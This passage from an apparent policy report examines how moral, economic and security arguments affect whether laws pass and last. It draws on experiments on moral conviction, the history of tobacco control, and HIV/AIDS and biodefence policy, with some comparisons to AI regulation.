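The moral arguments also made participants somewhat more likely to support a mayoral candidate who shared their view and refused to negotiate. The arguments did not clearly reduce support for a candidate who shared their view but would make concessions.

Other researchers have studied convictions that people already held. Across three studies in *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) found that people with more moralized attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. This happened on economic issues as well as others, so a dispute about taxes or wages can be as hard to settle as one about abortion. Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) used bargaining games based on political issues. Skitka and colleagues report that players with moral convictions took more aggressive positions and compromised less when they thought their opponent disagreed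 with them. These studies can't rule out that stubborn people are quicker to see issues in moral terms, but the experiment with hiring algorithms can, because it assigned the arguments at random.

A compromise can be especially offensive when it weighs a value that people regard as sacred, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied these taboo trade-offs. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and saving the hospital a million dollars. They condemned him if he chose the money, and they thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. In Tetlock's theory, as *Green and Good?* summarises it, people who feel this outrage judge the offender harshly, feel anger or disgust and want the offender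 punished.

A senator who offers to exempt small companies from a child-safety rule to save them money is proposing a taboo trade-off. Her supporters may object even if the exemption affects very few children and wins the votes the bill needs. She might do better to argue that the rule would make small companies stop offering a service that other vulnerable children depend on. People more easily forgive a choice between two sacred values, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off.

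### From conviction to a lasting law

If moral and economic arguments persuade equally well, their effects on conviction might be a reason to choose moral ones. The reasoning is that moral arguments create conviction, which mobilises supporters to defend a law and so makes it last.

Experiments provide good evidence that moral frames create conviction, at least for a few minutes. In two of their experiments, Kodapanakkal and colleagues surveyed participants twice, a week apart, but they presented the arguments in the second survey and measured the effect immediately, so the results don't show how long the conviction lasted. Longer studies suggest that moralizing an everyday habit takes some effort. Skitka and colleagues describe research in which participants watched videos about the suffering of farm animals in three separate sessions. Many came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue,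 but some reacted against the message and saw it as less of one. Attitudes to smoking became more moralized over five or six decades.

The evidence that moral conviction mobilises people is extensive but correlational. A meta-analysis of 39,085 cases on 40 issues, also reported in the review by Skitka and colleagues, found that people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to vote and take part in activism, on both the left and the right. Other studies found the same after controlling for attitude strength or partisanship. But these findings do not show that a conviction produced by a message has the same effect as one held for years.

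Even if conviction does cause activism, the effect of one message would be small. Suppose that conviction and activism have a correlation of 0.2, all of it because conviction causes activism. The harm-based argument against surveillance raised conviction by 0.24 standard deviations, so it would raise activism by 0.2 × 0.24, or about 0.05 standard deviations. That is roughly one point on the 0–100 scale, which would be hard to detect in most experiments. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, a study of messages about refugees, appeals to care and fairness increased people's intention to vote for a pro-refugee candidate, but did not change the other two attitudes measured or make people do more for refugees.

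These experiments provide no evidence that mobilised supporters defend a law, because none of them tracked what happened to one. The claim is plausible, since people who feel obliged to act may keep writing to legislators after news coverage ends. But they may feel obliged to the cause rather than to a particular statute. Someone who believes that releasing an untested AI system is wrong could easily dismiss a law with a 21-day testing period as a token measure, and do nothing when Congress proposes to repeal it.

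Moral conviction can also mobilise opponents. Reactions to the ruling on assisted suicide suggest that a legal decision does not settle an issue for people who think the decision is morally wrong. If a moral campaign for AI rules provokes an equally moral campaign against them, for example on free speech grounds, the law will have committed opponents as well as committed supporters.

Supporters with moral convictions may at least be harder to persuade to repeal a law. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite several studies in which people with moralized attitudes resisted group pressure and changed their minds less in response to arguments. That resistance would help a law survive once it costs companies money. But Skitka and colleagues describe the evidence on persuasion as mixed, and the kind of argument seems to matter. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019), in *Challenging Moral Attitudes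 With Moral Messages*, found that moral appeals were more persuasive than non-moral ones against attitudes with a moral basis, and less persuasive against other attitudes. Supporters of AI testing who dismiss complaints about its cost might be more troubled by a claim that delays to medical AI are killing patients.

### Conviction and the bargains that pass laws

The rival argument is that moral frames make laws less likely to pass. Legislators usually have to make concessions to build a majority. If moral arguments lead voters to reject concessions and punish politicians who make them, a bill may gain passionate supporters and still fail. For example, someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong may back a ban but oppose a testing law because they see it as permission to continue. *Moral Gridlock?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, argues more generally that moral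 arguments may suit groups campaigning on moral grounds but can also stop legislators from acting at all.

The rival argument has slightly better evidence, because a randomised experiment has shown that moral arguments make people concede less, while no experiment here has shown that they make people defend a law. But the effect was small, and the participants were members of the public playing for small sums. Legislators negotiate repeatedly with the same colleagues, often in private, and their party leaders can offer them other things in return for concessions. Conviction can even help a negotiator, because the other side may give her more of what she wants if it needs her vote and believes she will walk away.

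Both arguments could be right at different stages of a law's life. Repealing or weakening a law often takes a bargain too, and supporters who refuse to trade can block it. Moral conviction would then protect the status quo, whether that is a law or the lack of one. But opponents who win control of the government may not need a bargain, and they have little reason to keep a law that passed without concessions. Moral arguments therefore look most useful to advocates who already have a law or a secure majority. Advocates who still need votes from the other side have reason to try practical arguments first, since these changed as many minds about surveillance and hiring algorithms as moral arguments did, without making people less willing to compromise.

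## Tobacco control and the argument from harm to others

The experiments on moral arguments ended too soon to show how arguments affect laws. Tobacco control has a longer record, with more than sixty years of changes in both campaigners' arguments and the law. Campaigners first argued that cigarettes kill smokers. Most Americans came to believe this, but Congress did very little.

### A proven danger and a weak law

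On 11 January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men and called for "appropriate remedial action". *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (Nathanson 1999) describes how Congress responded. In 1965 it required cigarette packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" and barred states from requiring a stronger label, an early case of preemption. Between 1966 and 1976 it excluded tobacco from five laws covering packaging, drugs, consumer products and dangerous substances. Its one substantial restriction, passed in 1970, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television.

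The response was weak even though many Americans knew that smoking was dangerous. The share who agreed that it causes lung cancer rose from 41 percent in 1954 to 70 percent in 1970. But people saw the danger as one that smokers had chosen. In 1957 the American Cancer Society held that the decision to smoke "must be left to the judgment of individuals", who needed only the facts, and on that view a warning label is enough.

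The view also suited organisations that wanted to avoid a fight. A former official of the Society recalled that its divisions in tobacco-growing states expected to lose donations if it campaigned against tobacco. The American Medical Association refused to endorse the Surgeon General's report. The argument about smokers' health therefore doesn't fully explain why the law was weak. The industry also had strong allies in Congress, and its natural opponents were timid.

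The 1965 law required the Surgeon General to report on smoking every year, which gave campaigners new official evidence throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

### Harm to people who don't smoke

In early 1971 campaigners in Maryland founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP). In its first newsletter, GASP told non-smokers that their right to clean air was "superior to the right of the smoker to enjoy a harmful habit". This argument answered the objection that smoking is a personal choice, because an airline passenger has not agreed to breathe a stranger's smoke. Even someone who dislikes government interference can therefore accept a rule to protect her.

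Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Madison, Wisconsin, restricted it in restaurants in 1976, when there was still little evidence on second-hand smoke. The Surgeon General's reports first mentioned a possible danger in 1972 and did not make it their main subject until 1986. According to Nathanson, people need less proof to reject a risk that others impose on them than one they choose, and by then everyone knew that cigarettes were dangerous to smokers. The earlier research on smokers became politically useful once non-smokers, who had not consented to the risk, were also seen as victims.

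In 1978 the polling firm Roper warned the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, that the non-smokers' rights movement was the greatest single threat to the industry's viability. By 1993 more than 500 American communities had regulated smoking in some way, almost all of them since 1980, and by 1995 thirty states restricted it in restaurants.

American opinion changed more on the danger of secondhand smoke than on whether to ban smoking. The share of Americans who thought smoking endangered non-smokers rose from 46 percent in 1974 to 81 percent in 1987, but support for banning smoking in restaurants never exceeded 23 percent in surveys up to 1987. Early rules, such as no-smoking sections, were in line with these views. Most complete bans in restaurants and bars came in the mid-1990s or later.

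The bans improved health, though by less than early results suggested. Heart attack admissions in Helena, Montana, fell by about 40 percent during a six-month local ban in 2002. Sims and colleagues (2010) found that admissions across England fell by 2.4 percent after its 2007 ban.

Innocent victims were not enough to win strong laws. Gun control campaigners could also point to them, including murdered schoolchildren, but made much less progress. Nathanson compares the anti-smoking and gun control movements and notes that scientists agreed about cigarettes while scholars of gun violence did not, and that 42 percent of Americans in a 1993 poll thought a gun made a home safer. Anti-smoking groups also organised better locally. She credits their success to a credible threat, broad mobilisation and weaknesses in the opposition, but warns that activism may sometimes have resulted from political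 change rather than caused it. With only two cases, we cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

The campaign also changed how people judged smokers. In 1999 the psychologists Paul Rozin and Leher Singh compared American students with their parents and grandparents and found that moral disapproval of smoking went together with disgust. Some of this was deliberate, since GASP wanted "to make smoking so unpopular that smokers would quit". The stigma fell increasingly on people with less schooling and less money. In the mid-1950s American men in white-collar and blue-collar jobs smoked at almost the same rate, but by 1994 people without a high school education smoked about as much as the most educated had in 1966.

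Some employers later refused to hire smokers. McDaniel, Cadman and colleagues (2015), in *Smoking or My Job?*, found 1,159 US media items about these policies from 1995 to 2013. The most common reason given was to cut healthcare costs. Someone who smokes only at home does not harm colleagues' lungs, so penalties that began as a way to protect bystanders now also applied to people who endangered only themselves.

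### Children, deceit and the 1998 settlement

Harm to bystanders could justify rules about where people smoke, but it was a weaker reason to control what companies sold. In the 1990s campaigners also answered the claim that smokers choose the risk by pointing out that many smokers had started as children and that the companies had lied to smokers.

In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that nicotine was a drug and proposed rules aimed mainly at protecting children. The first of these took effect in March 1997. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency the power to issue these rules. The case for protecting children had led to binding rules, but they did not last because no statute authorized them.

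The focus on children also narrowed the case against tobacco. Menashe and Siegel (1998) studied how front-page stories in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* framed tobacco from 1985 to 1996. *Media Coverage of the Tobacco Settlement Expenditure* (Reese and Hilson, 2014) draws on that study to describe how the message that tobacco is deadly to everyone was diluted to one that it is a problem for young people. A cigarette company can agree that children should not smoke and add that adults may decide for themselves, a position the American Cancer Society held in 1957. *Newspaper coverage of South African tobacco issues, 1997-2001* (Phaswana and Peltzer) lists "concern about teenagers and youth" among the industry's own dominant frames, alongside jobs and the economy.

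The charge of deceit was harder for companies to endorse. Internal documents leaked in the mid-1990s showed that executives had known nicotine was addictive while the industry denied it in public. From 1994, states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They combined the moral charge of deceit with an economic version of the argument from harm to others, since taxpayers had not chosen to pay for smokers' illnesses, even if a jury might blame the smokers for them.

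Congress rejected a major tobacco bill in June 1998. In November, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop targeting young people, give up billboard ads and cartoon characters, and close the Tobacco Institute. In return, the states dropped their claims. Manufacturers raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost immediately. The share of American high school seniors who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.5 percent in 1997 to about 3 percent in 2023, though taxes, smoke-free laws and vaping also played a part.

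The agreement has lasted, partly because it gave state governments a reason to protect it. But it also gave them an interest in the industry's survival, because the annual payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell and several states borrowed against future payments. In 2003, when an Illinois court required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal, more than 30 states supported reducing the bond because they feared the company would miss its next payment.

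Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes, ended descriptions such as "light" and charged the companies fees to fund the regulator. Both of the 1990s arguments contributed. Congress banned the flavours because they attracted children, and the Act's findings cited a 2006 federal ruling that the companies had deceived the public. But Congress exempted menthol and prohibited the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris supported the bill. Courtemanche and colleagues (2017) found that the flavour ban reduced adolescents' likelihood of smoking by 17 percent, but that those who still smoked became more likely to use menthol.

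### The treaty and plain packaging

Campaigners took the arguments about harm to bystanders and industry deceit into international law. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which came into force in 2005, requires its parties to protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public places. It also requires them to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests, a provision that makes little sense unless governments expect the industry to mislead them. More than 180 parties have joined the convention, but the United States signed it and never ratified it.

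It is hard to tell how much the treaty achieved. Gravely and colleagues (2017) compared 126 countries and found that each additional major measure fully in force was associated with a fall in smoking of about 1.6 percentage points. Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found no sign that the treaty had accelerated the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption. Both findings can be right if the measures work but many countries would have adopted them without the treaty or did not enforce them. The treaty's members also struggle to agree on stronger steps. *Mixed progress in global tobacco control* reports that in February 2024 they could not reach a consensus on the next steps in regulating tobacco products.

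Australia introduced plain packaging in December 2012, replacing logos and colours with a drab brown pack. The government argued that branded packs appealed to young people and misled smokers about the risks. Its own evaluation attributed a 0.55 percentage point fall in the smoking rate over 34 months, about a quarter of the total decline, to the new packs and the larger graphic warnings introduced with them. The policy survived challenges in Australia's High Court, an investment tribunal and the World Trade Organization.

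### Jobs, smuggling and tax revenue

The industry responded mainly with economic arguments, claiming that regulation would destroy jobs, hurt farmers and shopkeepers, reduce tax revenue and encourage smuggling. In *Unpacking complexities surrounding tobacco control policy formulation and tobacco industry interference*, a study of South Africa, one interviewee recalled the industry claiming that a smoking ban put 300,000 jobs at risk. Another interviewee had asked parliament to freeze tobacco taxes for three years to curb illegal trade.

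The World Bank answered many of these claims in *Curbing the Epidemic* (1999). People who give up cigarettes spend the money on something else, which creates jobs in other industries. Only a few economies, such as Malawi and Zimbabwe, depended heavily enough on growing tobacco to face a serious loss. Higher taxes would also raise revenue, because a 10 percent price increase cuts consumption by only about 4 percent in rich countries and 8 percent in poorer ones.

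For example, suppose a pack costs $10, half of it tax, and the government adds another $1 of tax. If sales fall by 4 percent, shops sell 96 packs for every 100 they sold before, and tax revenue rises from 100 × $5 = $500 to 96 × $6 = $576. A finance minister can therefore support a tobacco tax for the revenue alone.

Poorer smokers bear much of the cost of tobacco taxes. Ait Ouakrim, Howe and colleagues (2024), in *Who pays the price for New Zealand's tobacco backflip?*, defend these taxes as progressive because people on low incomes respond more to prices, and so gain more in health. But they acknowledge that those who keep smoking as much as before lose a large part of their disposable income. A tax may benefit a group on average and still make many of its members poorer.

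The smuggling argument also has some basis. *Legal tobacco sales fall* (Farrar, 2026) quotes New Zealand's associate health minister, Casey Costello, on a drop of more than 20 percent in the volume of tobacco sold in 2025. She thought black-market cigarettes were probably part of the reason. That makes legal sales a poor measure of whether people are quitting.

### Two bans on sales to the next generation

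The World Bank's answer works for a tax because smokers keep paying it, but not for a policy that aims to end smoking. New Zealand passed such a law in December 2022. According to RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024), the law would have banned tobacco sales to anyone born after 1 January 2009, cut the number of outlets from 6,000 to 600 and removed 95 percent of the nicotine from cigarettes.

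Its supporters made moral and economic arguments. *The Political Determinants of Oral Health Inequalities* describes how Māori leaders presented tobacco as a product of colonialism and called for a return to the country's original tobacco-free status. Modelling predicted NZ$1.3 billion in healthcare savings and more than 8,000 fewer deaths over 20 years. A large majority of the population also supported the law, according to Ait Ouakrim and colleagues.

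A new coalition repealed the law under urgency on 28 February 2024. The incoming finance minister, Nicola Willis, had said that tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts (Canty and Hefler, 2023, *Thank you for smoking*). Tobacco tax had raised NZ$1.67 billion in 2022–23. Ait Ouakrim and colleagues estimated that keeping the law would have saved citizens US$22.4 billion in spending on tobacco by 2040 but cost the government US$10.3 billion in tax. Economic arguments could therefore support either side, depending on whether the speaker counted citizens' savings or government revenue.

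Another reason for the repeal, besides revenue, was that Willis's National Party needed two smaller parties to govern, and she said both were "insistent" on repeal, The Examination reported. Officially, the New Zealand Government (2024) wanted to rely instead on services to help people stop smoking, alternative products and publicity campaigns. According to the New Zealand Government's *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Amendment Bill* (2024), Cabinet had also suspended the requirement for a regulatory impact statement on repeals in its 100-day plan, so ministers did not have to publish a formal assessment of the repeal's likely effects.

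The law was also easy to repeal because nobody had yet benefited from its three main measures, which were due to start in 2024, 2025 and 2027. Shopkeepers, however, knew what they stood to lose. *Looking back and planning ahead* describes how the two largest tobacco companies backed their complaints, including through a "Save our Stores" campaign that looked like a community effort. The people who would have gained most were teenagers whom the law would have stopped from taking up smoking, but no teenager could know that she was one of them. Even a popular moral cause may lack defenders if the people it would help cannot identify themselves.

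In August 2026, Labour promised to restore the generational policy, according to Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Election 2026* (2026). The final election results in November left the left-wing parties unable to form a government (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026), so restoration is unlikely soon.

The UK has gone ahead with a similar ban. A Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it in October 2023, and the Tobacco and Vapes Act became law under Labour in April 2026. It will be an offence from 1 January 2027 to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). The main reason for such bans, according to *UK policymaker and expert perspectives on the smoke-free generation policy*, is to stop children from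 starting to smoke. *New year, new smokefree future*, from the charity Action on Smoking and Health, cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2 percent in 2023 to almost zero by 2050.

The British ban has better prospects than New Zealand's had. Governments of both main parties have backed it, and it doesn't include a nicotine limit like the one that would probably have reduced New Zealand's revenue quickly. The oldest people it covers turn 18 on the day it starts, so the Treasury will lose tobacco revenue gradually. Even a tobacco executive, Peter Nixon of Philip Morris International, called the Act a step forward in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (2026). But as of early December 2026, the ban had not yet stopped any sales or faced a government that wanted to recover the lost revenue.

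### Where the comparison with AI fails

Tobacco has little strategic value. A government that reduces smoking may lose tax revenue, farm jobs and some exports, but it does not give rival countries a strategic advantage. Tobacco companies therefore could not argue that regulation would put the country behind in a race with its rivals, yet they still delayed serious federal regulation in the United States for 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. AI developers can make the same claims about jobs and growth, and can also claim that national survival is at stake.

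Researchers could also count tobacco's victims. In 1954 Hammond and Horn published a comparison of death rates between smokers and nonsmokers in a group of 187,766 men. States could later estimate what the illnesses cost them and sue to recover the money. Some harms from AI, such as fraud, can be counted in a similar way. But no one can count the victims of a catastrophe that has never happened, so advocates of rules to prevent one have to argue from incidents, tests and forecasts, which opponents can dispute more easily than a death rate.

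Campaigners for AI regulation start with one advantage, though. Anti-smoking groups took until the 1970s to find a victim who had not chosen the risk. A dangerous AI system could harm people who have never used one, so the argument that adults may take their own risks protects its developer much less than it protected cigarette companies.

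## Security frames and the record of biosecurity policy

People who want governments to prepare for epidemics can plausibly present disease as a threat to the state, which tobacco campaigners could not do with cigarettes. Diseases cross borders, weaken armies and can serve as weapons. Advocates have often made this argument since the 1990s, and governments have spent billions of dollars partly because of it. Few policies outside war and nuclear arms control offer a better test of a security frame.

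### From mentioning security to securitization

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their theory, a speaker, usually someone with political authority, claims that something is in mortal danger. This is typically a state, but it can also be an economy, a culture or the environment. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights.

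On this theory, calling something a security issue is itself an act, which E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* compares to making a promise or naming a ship. Buzan and his co-authors call the claim itself a "securitizing move", whether or not it succeeds. It succeeds if the audience would now tolerate an emergency measure, even if the government doesn't take one.

Most talk about security in health policy is much milder. A minister who lists influenza's effect on the army among several reasons to buy vaccines has only mentioned security. If she claims that influenza will destroy the country unless the government acts at once, she has made a securitizing move. If parliament then lets her close the borders by decree, she has securitized influenza. A security frame can therefore succeed without securitizing anything, for example by helping to win a bigger vaccine budget.

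The three authors did not recommend securitization. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes their group, the Copenhagen School, as worried that security language could lead to escalating responses outside legal and political constraints.

### The case for calling a disease a threat

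Advocates who use security frames anyway rely on some version of this argument:

1. Governments give security threats priority over other problems.
2. Priority releases money, because legislatures spend more freely on defence than on health or foreign aid.
3. Rival parties can agree on protecting the country when they agree on little else.
4. Threats outlast governments, so policies against them survive elections.

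Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a frightened legislature might vote for a large sum once and then lose interest. If all the claims are true, an advocate should describe a problem as a security threat whenever she honestly can.

### HIV/AIDS at the Security Council

On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first debate on a disease. Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador, had put HIV/AIDS on the agenda, and Vice-President Al Gore chaired the meeting. USA Today later reported that Holbrooke had to overcome opposition from Russia and China. Supporters of the security argument expected AIDS to kill so many soldiers, officials and teachers, and orphan so many children, that some of the worst-affected states would collapse. Infected peacekeepers could also spread the virus.

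The political scientist Dennis Altman explained in 2003 the tactical appeal of treating AIDS as a security issue. Doing so would make AIDS a concern of the whole government, whereas as a health issue it belonged to a single ministry, often one without much influence.

In July 2000 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1308, which warned that the AIDS epidemic, if unchecked, could endanger stability and security. Its practical provisions were modest, dealing mainly with prevention, voluntary testing and counselling for peacekeepers, and came with no money. Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, told the Council in 2005 that the resolution had transformed how the world saw AIDS, though he had been closely involved in the Council's discussions.

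The security frame clearly got AIDS discussed in a forum where diplomats had never discussed disease. Its effect on later government action is harder to isolate, because the price of treatment also fell and activists were already demanding treatment for Africans on moral grounds. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered HIV treatment for about $350 a year, when it cost $10,000 or more in rich countries. That made treating millions of Africans look affordable.

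In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe (2006) accepted that security language could bring attention and resources but thought it had hidden risks. It could shift the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override patients' civil liberties. Governments might treat their soldiers and elites first. Help for foreigners would depend on the donor's national interest instead of altruism, and presenting the disease as an overwhelming threat could undo efforts to reduce stigma. He concluded that securitization theory could not settle whether the benefits outweighed these risks. Elbe had argued in another article for recognising the security side of AIDS, partly so that the international response would match the size of the problem.

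The security case also relied on predictions that soon looked doubtful. A 2005 review for the UN's AIDS programme by Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins found little evidence for many of the claims about armies and state collapse. Advocates who win priority for a disease by forecasting state collapse may lose that priority when the state survives, even if the disease is still killing people.

### PEPFAR and its several justifications

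In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which was to spend $15 billion over five years, mostly in Africa. He called it "a work of mercy". The Act that Congress passed in May also described HIV/AIDS as a security issue, and the House approved it by 375 votes to 41.

Religious arguments seem to have done more than security arguments to win over some conservatives. Sen. Jesse Helms of North Carolina had long opposed foreign aid and spending on AIDS, and he chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when Holbrooke took AIDS to the Security Council. In March 2002 he asked for another $500 million to stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and he attributed his change of mind to conscience and faith. These may not have been his real reasons, but he chose to give them even though the security argument was well known by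 then.

Congress renewed PEPFAR in 2008, 2013 and 2018. According to WBHM's *PEPFAR escaped the rescission ax. But where does it stand?*, the programme has spent more than $120 billion in over 50 countries and, by its own account, saved 26 million lives. Agreement between the parties weakened because some Republicans made a moral case against PEPFAR, alleging that it promoted abortion. In 2024 Congress extended it for only one year.

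On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day halt to most foreign aid. NPR's *Trump pauses funding for anti-HIV program that prevented 26 million AIDS deaths* (2025) reported that the only exceptions were emergency humanitarian aid and military financing for Israel and Egypt. The halt also stopped the work of PEPFAR, the US anti-HIV program. A waiver later allowed some life-saving services to resume, but there were problems with payments and approvals. Johnson's *Two-minute take* describes a Christian maternity clinic in Côte d'Ivoire that struggled to restart work the waiver covered. By the end of the year the administration had dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and terminated 80 percent of global health awards, according to Public Citizen's *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026).

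Congress protected PEPFAR's budget better than its operations. In July 2025, senators removed a $400 million cut to the programme from a package of spending cancellations. For the 2026 budget year, legislators largely rejected the administration's proposed aid cuts (First Focus, *A Hopeful Message for U.S. Foreign Assistance*). But *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that large sums Congress had approved were still unspent in September 2026.

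The effects were uneven. Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar (2026), in *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, compared July to September 2025 with the same months of 2024:

| People in the quarter | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving HIV treatment | 20.4 million | 20.3 million | Roughly stable |
| Newly enrolled on treatment | 463,500 | 389,100 | −16% |
| Newly taking preventive drugs | 659,400 | 388,000 | −41% |
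| Orphans, vulnerable children and relatives served | 6.5 million | 1.7 million | −74% |

The fall in services for orphans may be smaller than reported, because the government made reporting on them optional during the year. The State Department did not release figures for the first nine months of the 2025 budget year, when most of the disruption happened.

In September 2025 the administration published an "America First Global Health Strategy", which justifies health aid by its benefits to American safety, strength and prosperity. It focuses on medicines, frontline workers and bilateral agreements. This is close to what Elbe feared, because treatment and outbreak detection are easier to defend than support for orphans when aid is judged by the donor's interest. But his warnings about military control and favouritism towards elites fit PEPFAR poorly, since it mainly treated civilians.

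PEPFAR always had both a moral and a security frame, so it can't show which lasts longer. It survived for 22 years under presidents of both parties, a good record for foreign aid. Its weakness was that most people who depended on it could not vote in American elections. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and the Center for Global Development's *How the New Congress Can Shape the Unfinished Global Health Transition* lists six areas of the new system that Congress could still change.

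### Money after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from about $500 million in the 2001 budget year to about $4 billion in 2002. The Senate passed a bioterrorism law in 2002 by 98 votes to 0. In 2004 it voted 99 to 0 for Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments against biological and other weapons.

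This case supports the claims about money and party agreement more strongly than any other here. But the anthrax letters arrived weeks after the September 11 attacks, so Congress would probably have voted for many biodefence measures however their supporters had described them.

The security frame may have had more influence on which research the money funded. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that federal grants for research on likely bioweapons had increased about fifteenfold since the late 1990s, while grants for research on other disease-causing bacteria had fallen by 27 percent. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research, replied that the biodefence money was new and had not been taken from other research. Even if they were right, research on ordinary infections that killed more people than anthrax had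 a weaker claim to that money.

At the end of 2002 the Bush administration announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox in case terrorists released it. Only about 40,000 agreed. The vaccine had known side effects, and nobody had shown that an attack was likely. In the terms of securitization theory, Congress was an audience that accepted the security claim, but the plan also needed the cooperation of health workers, who were harder to convince.

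The FBI concluded in 2010 that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the letters. He had died before any trial, and a scientific panel later judged that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the attack that justified expanding biodefence was carried out by someone who worked in it, and the expansion gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens.

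Annual federal grants for emergency preparedness in state and local health departments also fell, from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a drop of 28 percent before adjusting for inflation.

### Panic and neglect

Public health experts call this pattern a cycle of panic and neglect.

| Shock | What the president asked for | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion | Approved $6.1 billion in two instalments |
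| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | Approved $5.4 billion, some of which officials moved to Zika in 2016 |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9 billion | Approved $1.1 billion after seven months |
| COVID-19, for future pandemics | A $65.3 billion plan in 2021, then $88.2 billion in the 2022 budget request | Enacted neither |

Congress continued to neglect pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, even though the disease killed more than a million Americans and the Biden administration explicitly treated preparing for the next pandemic as a matter of national security. Congress spent trillions of dollars on the emergency but would not fund the long-term plan. In June 2023 it took back about $27 billion of unspent COVID money as part of a deal on the national debt.

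Congress did more for biodefence after anthrax killed five people than it did for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 killed a million. One likely reason is that an attack has a perpetrator whom everyone can oppose. Another is that by 2021 the parties had taken opposite sides on masks, vaccines and lockdowns, so a call for preparedness sounded like a judgment on the pandemic response. Congress was also tired of spending. A security frame seems to help rival parties agree when they haven't yet taken sides, but it could not undo the existing division over COVID-19.

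Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but the second Trump administration left it largely unstaffed. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was still urging the president to restore White House capacity. The health department also ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, in August 2025. The technology's possible value in a biological attack did not persuade officials who doubted it.

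International funding has followed a similar path. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the world needed an extra $10.5 billion a year to prepare for pandemics. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund that autumn, and it raised about $2 billion over its first two years.

Advocates have responded by strengthening the security argument. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats disease monitoring, medical readiness and supply chains as means of deterrence, an idea more familiar from nuclear strategy. This might make disease monitoring easier to fund from defence budgets, but it also makes the case for clinics and laboratories depend on the likelihood of an attack.

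### Whose security?

Security frames tend to favour the diseases that frighten rich countries. WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency on 8 August 2014, after more than 900 people had died. Critics noted that the declaration came soon after two American aid workers fell ill. The following month, the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to peace, and the US sent about 3,000 troops at Liberia's request to help. Diarrhoeal disease kills far more African children in a normal year than Ebola does, but it rarely spreads to Europe or North America.

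Poorer countries can notice this and refuse to cooperate. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories. By then it had more human deaths from the virus than any other country. An Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not expect to get. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed national sovereignty over the virus.

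The United States and its allies treated sample sharing as a security issue because scientists need samples to track a virus and design vaccines. Holbrooke, who had taken AIDS to the Security Council, co-wrote a 2008 Washington Post article warning that Indonesia's policy put global health at risk. Supari thought the system protected people elsewhere. She also suspected that foreign laboratories might use samples to make weapons, and a US Navy medical laboratory in Jakarta added to her suspicion. Indonesia later ended the laboratory's operations.

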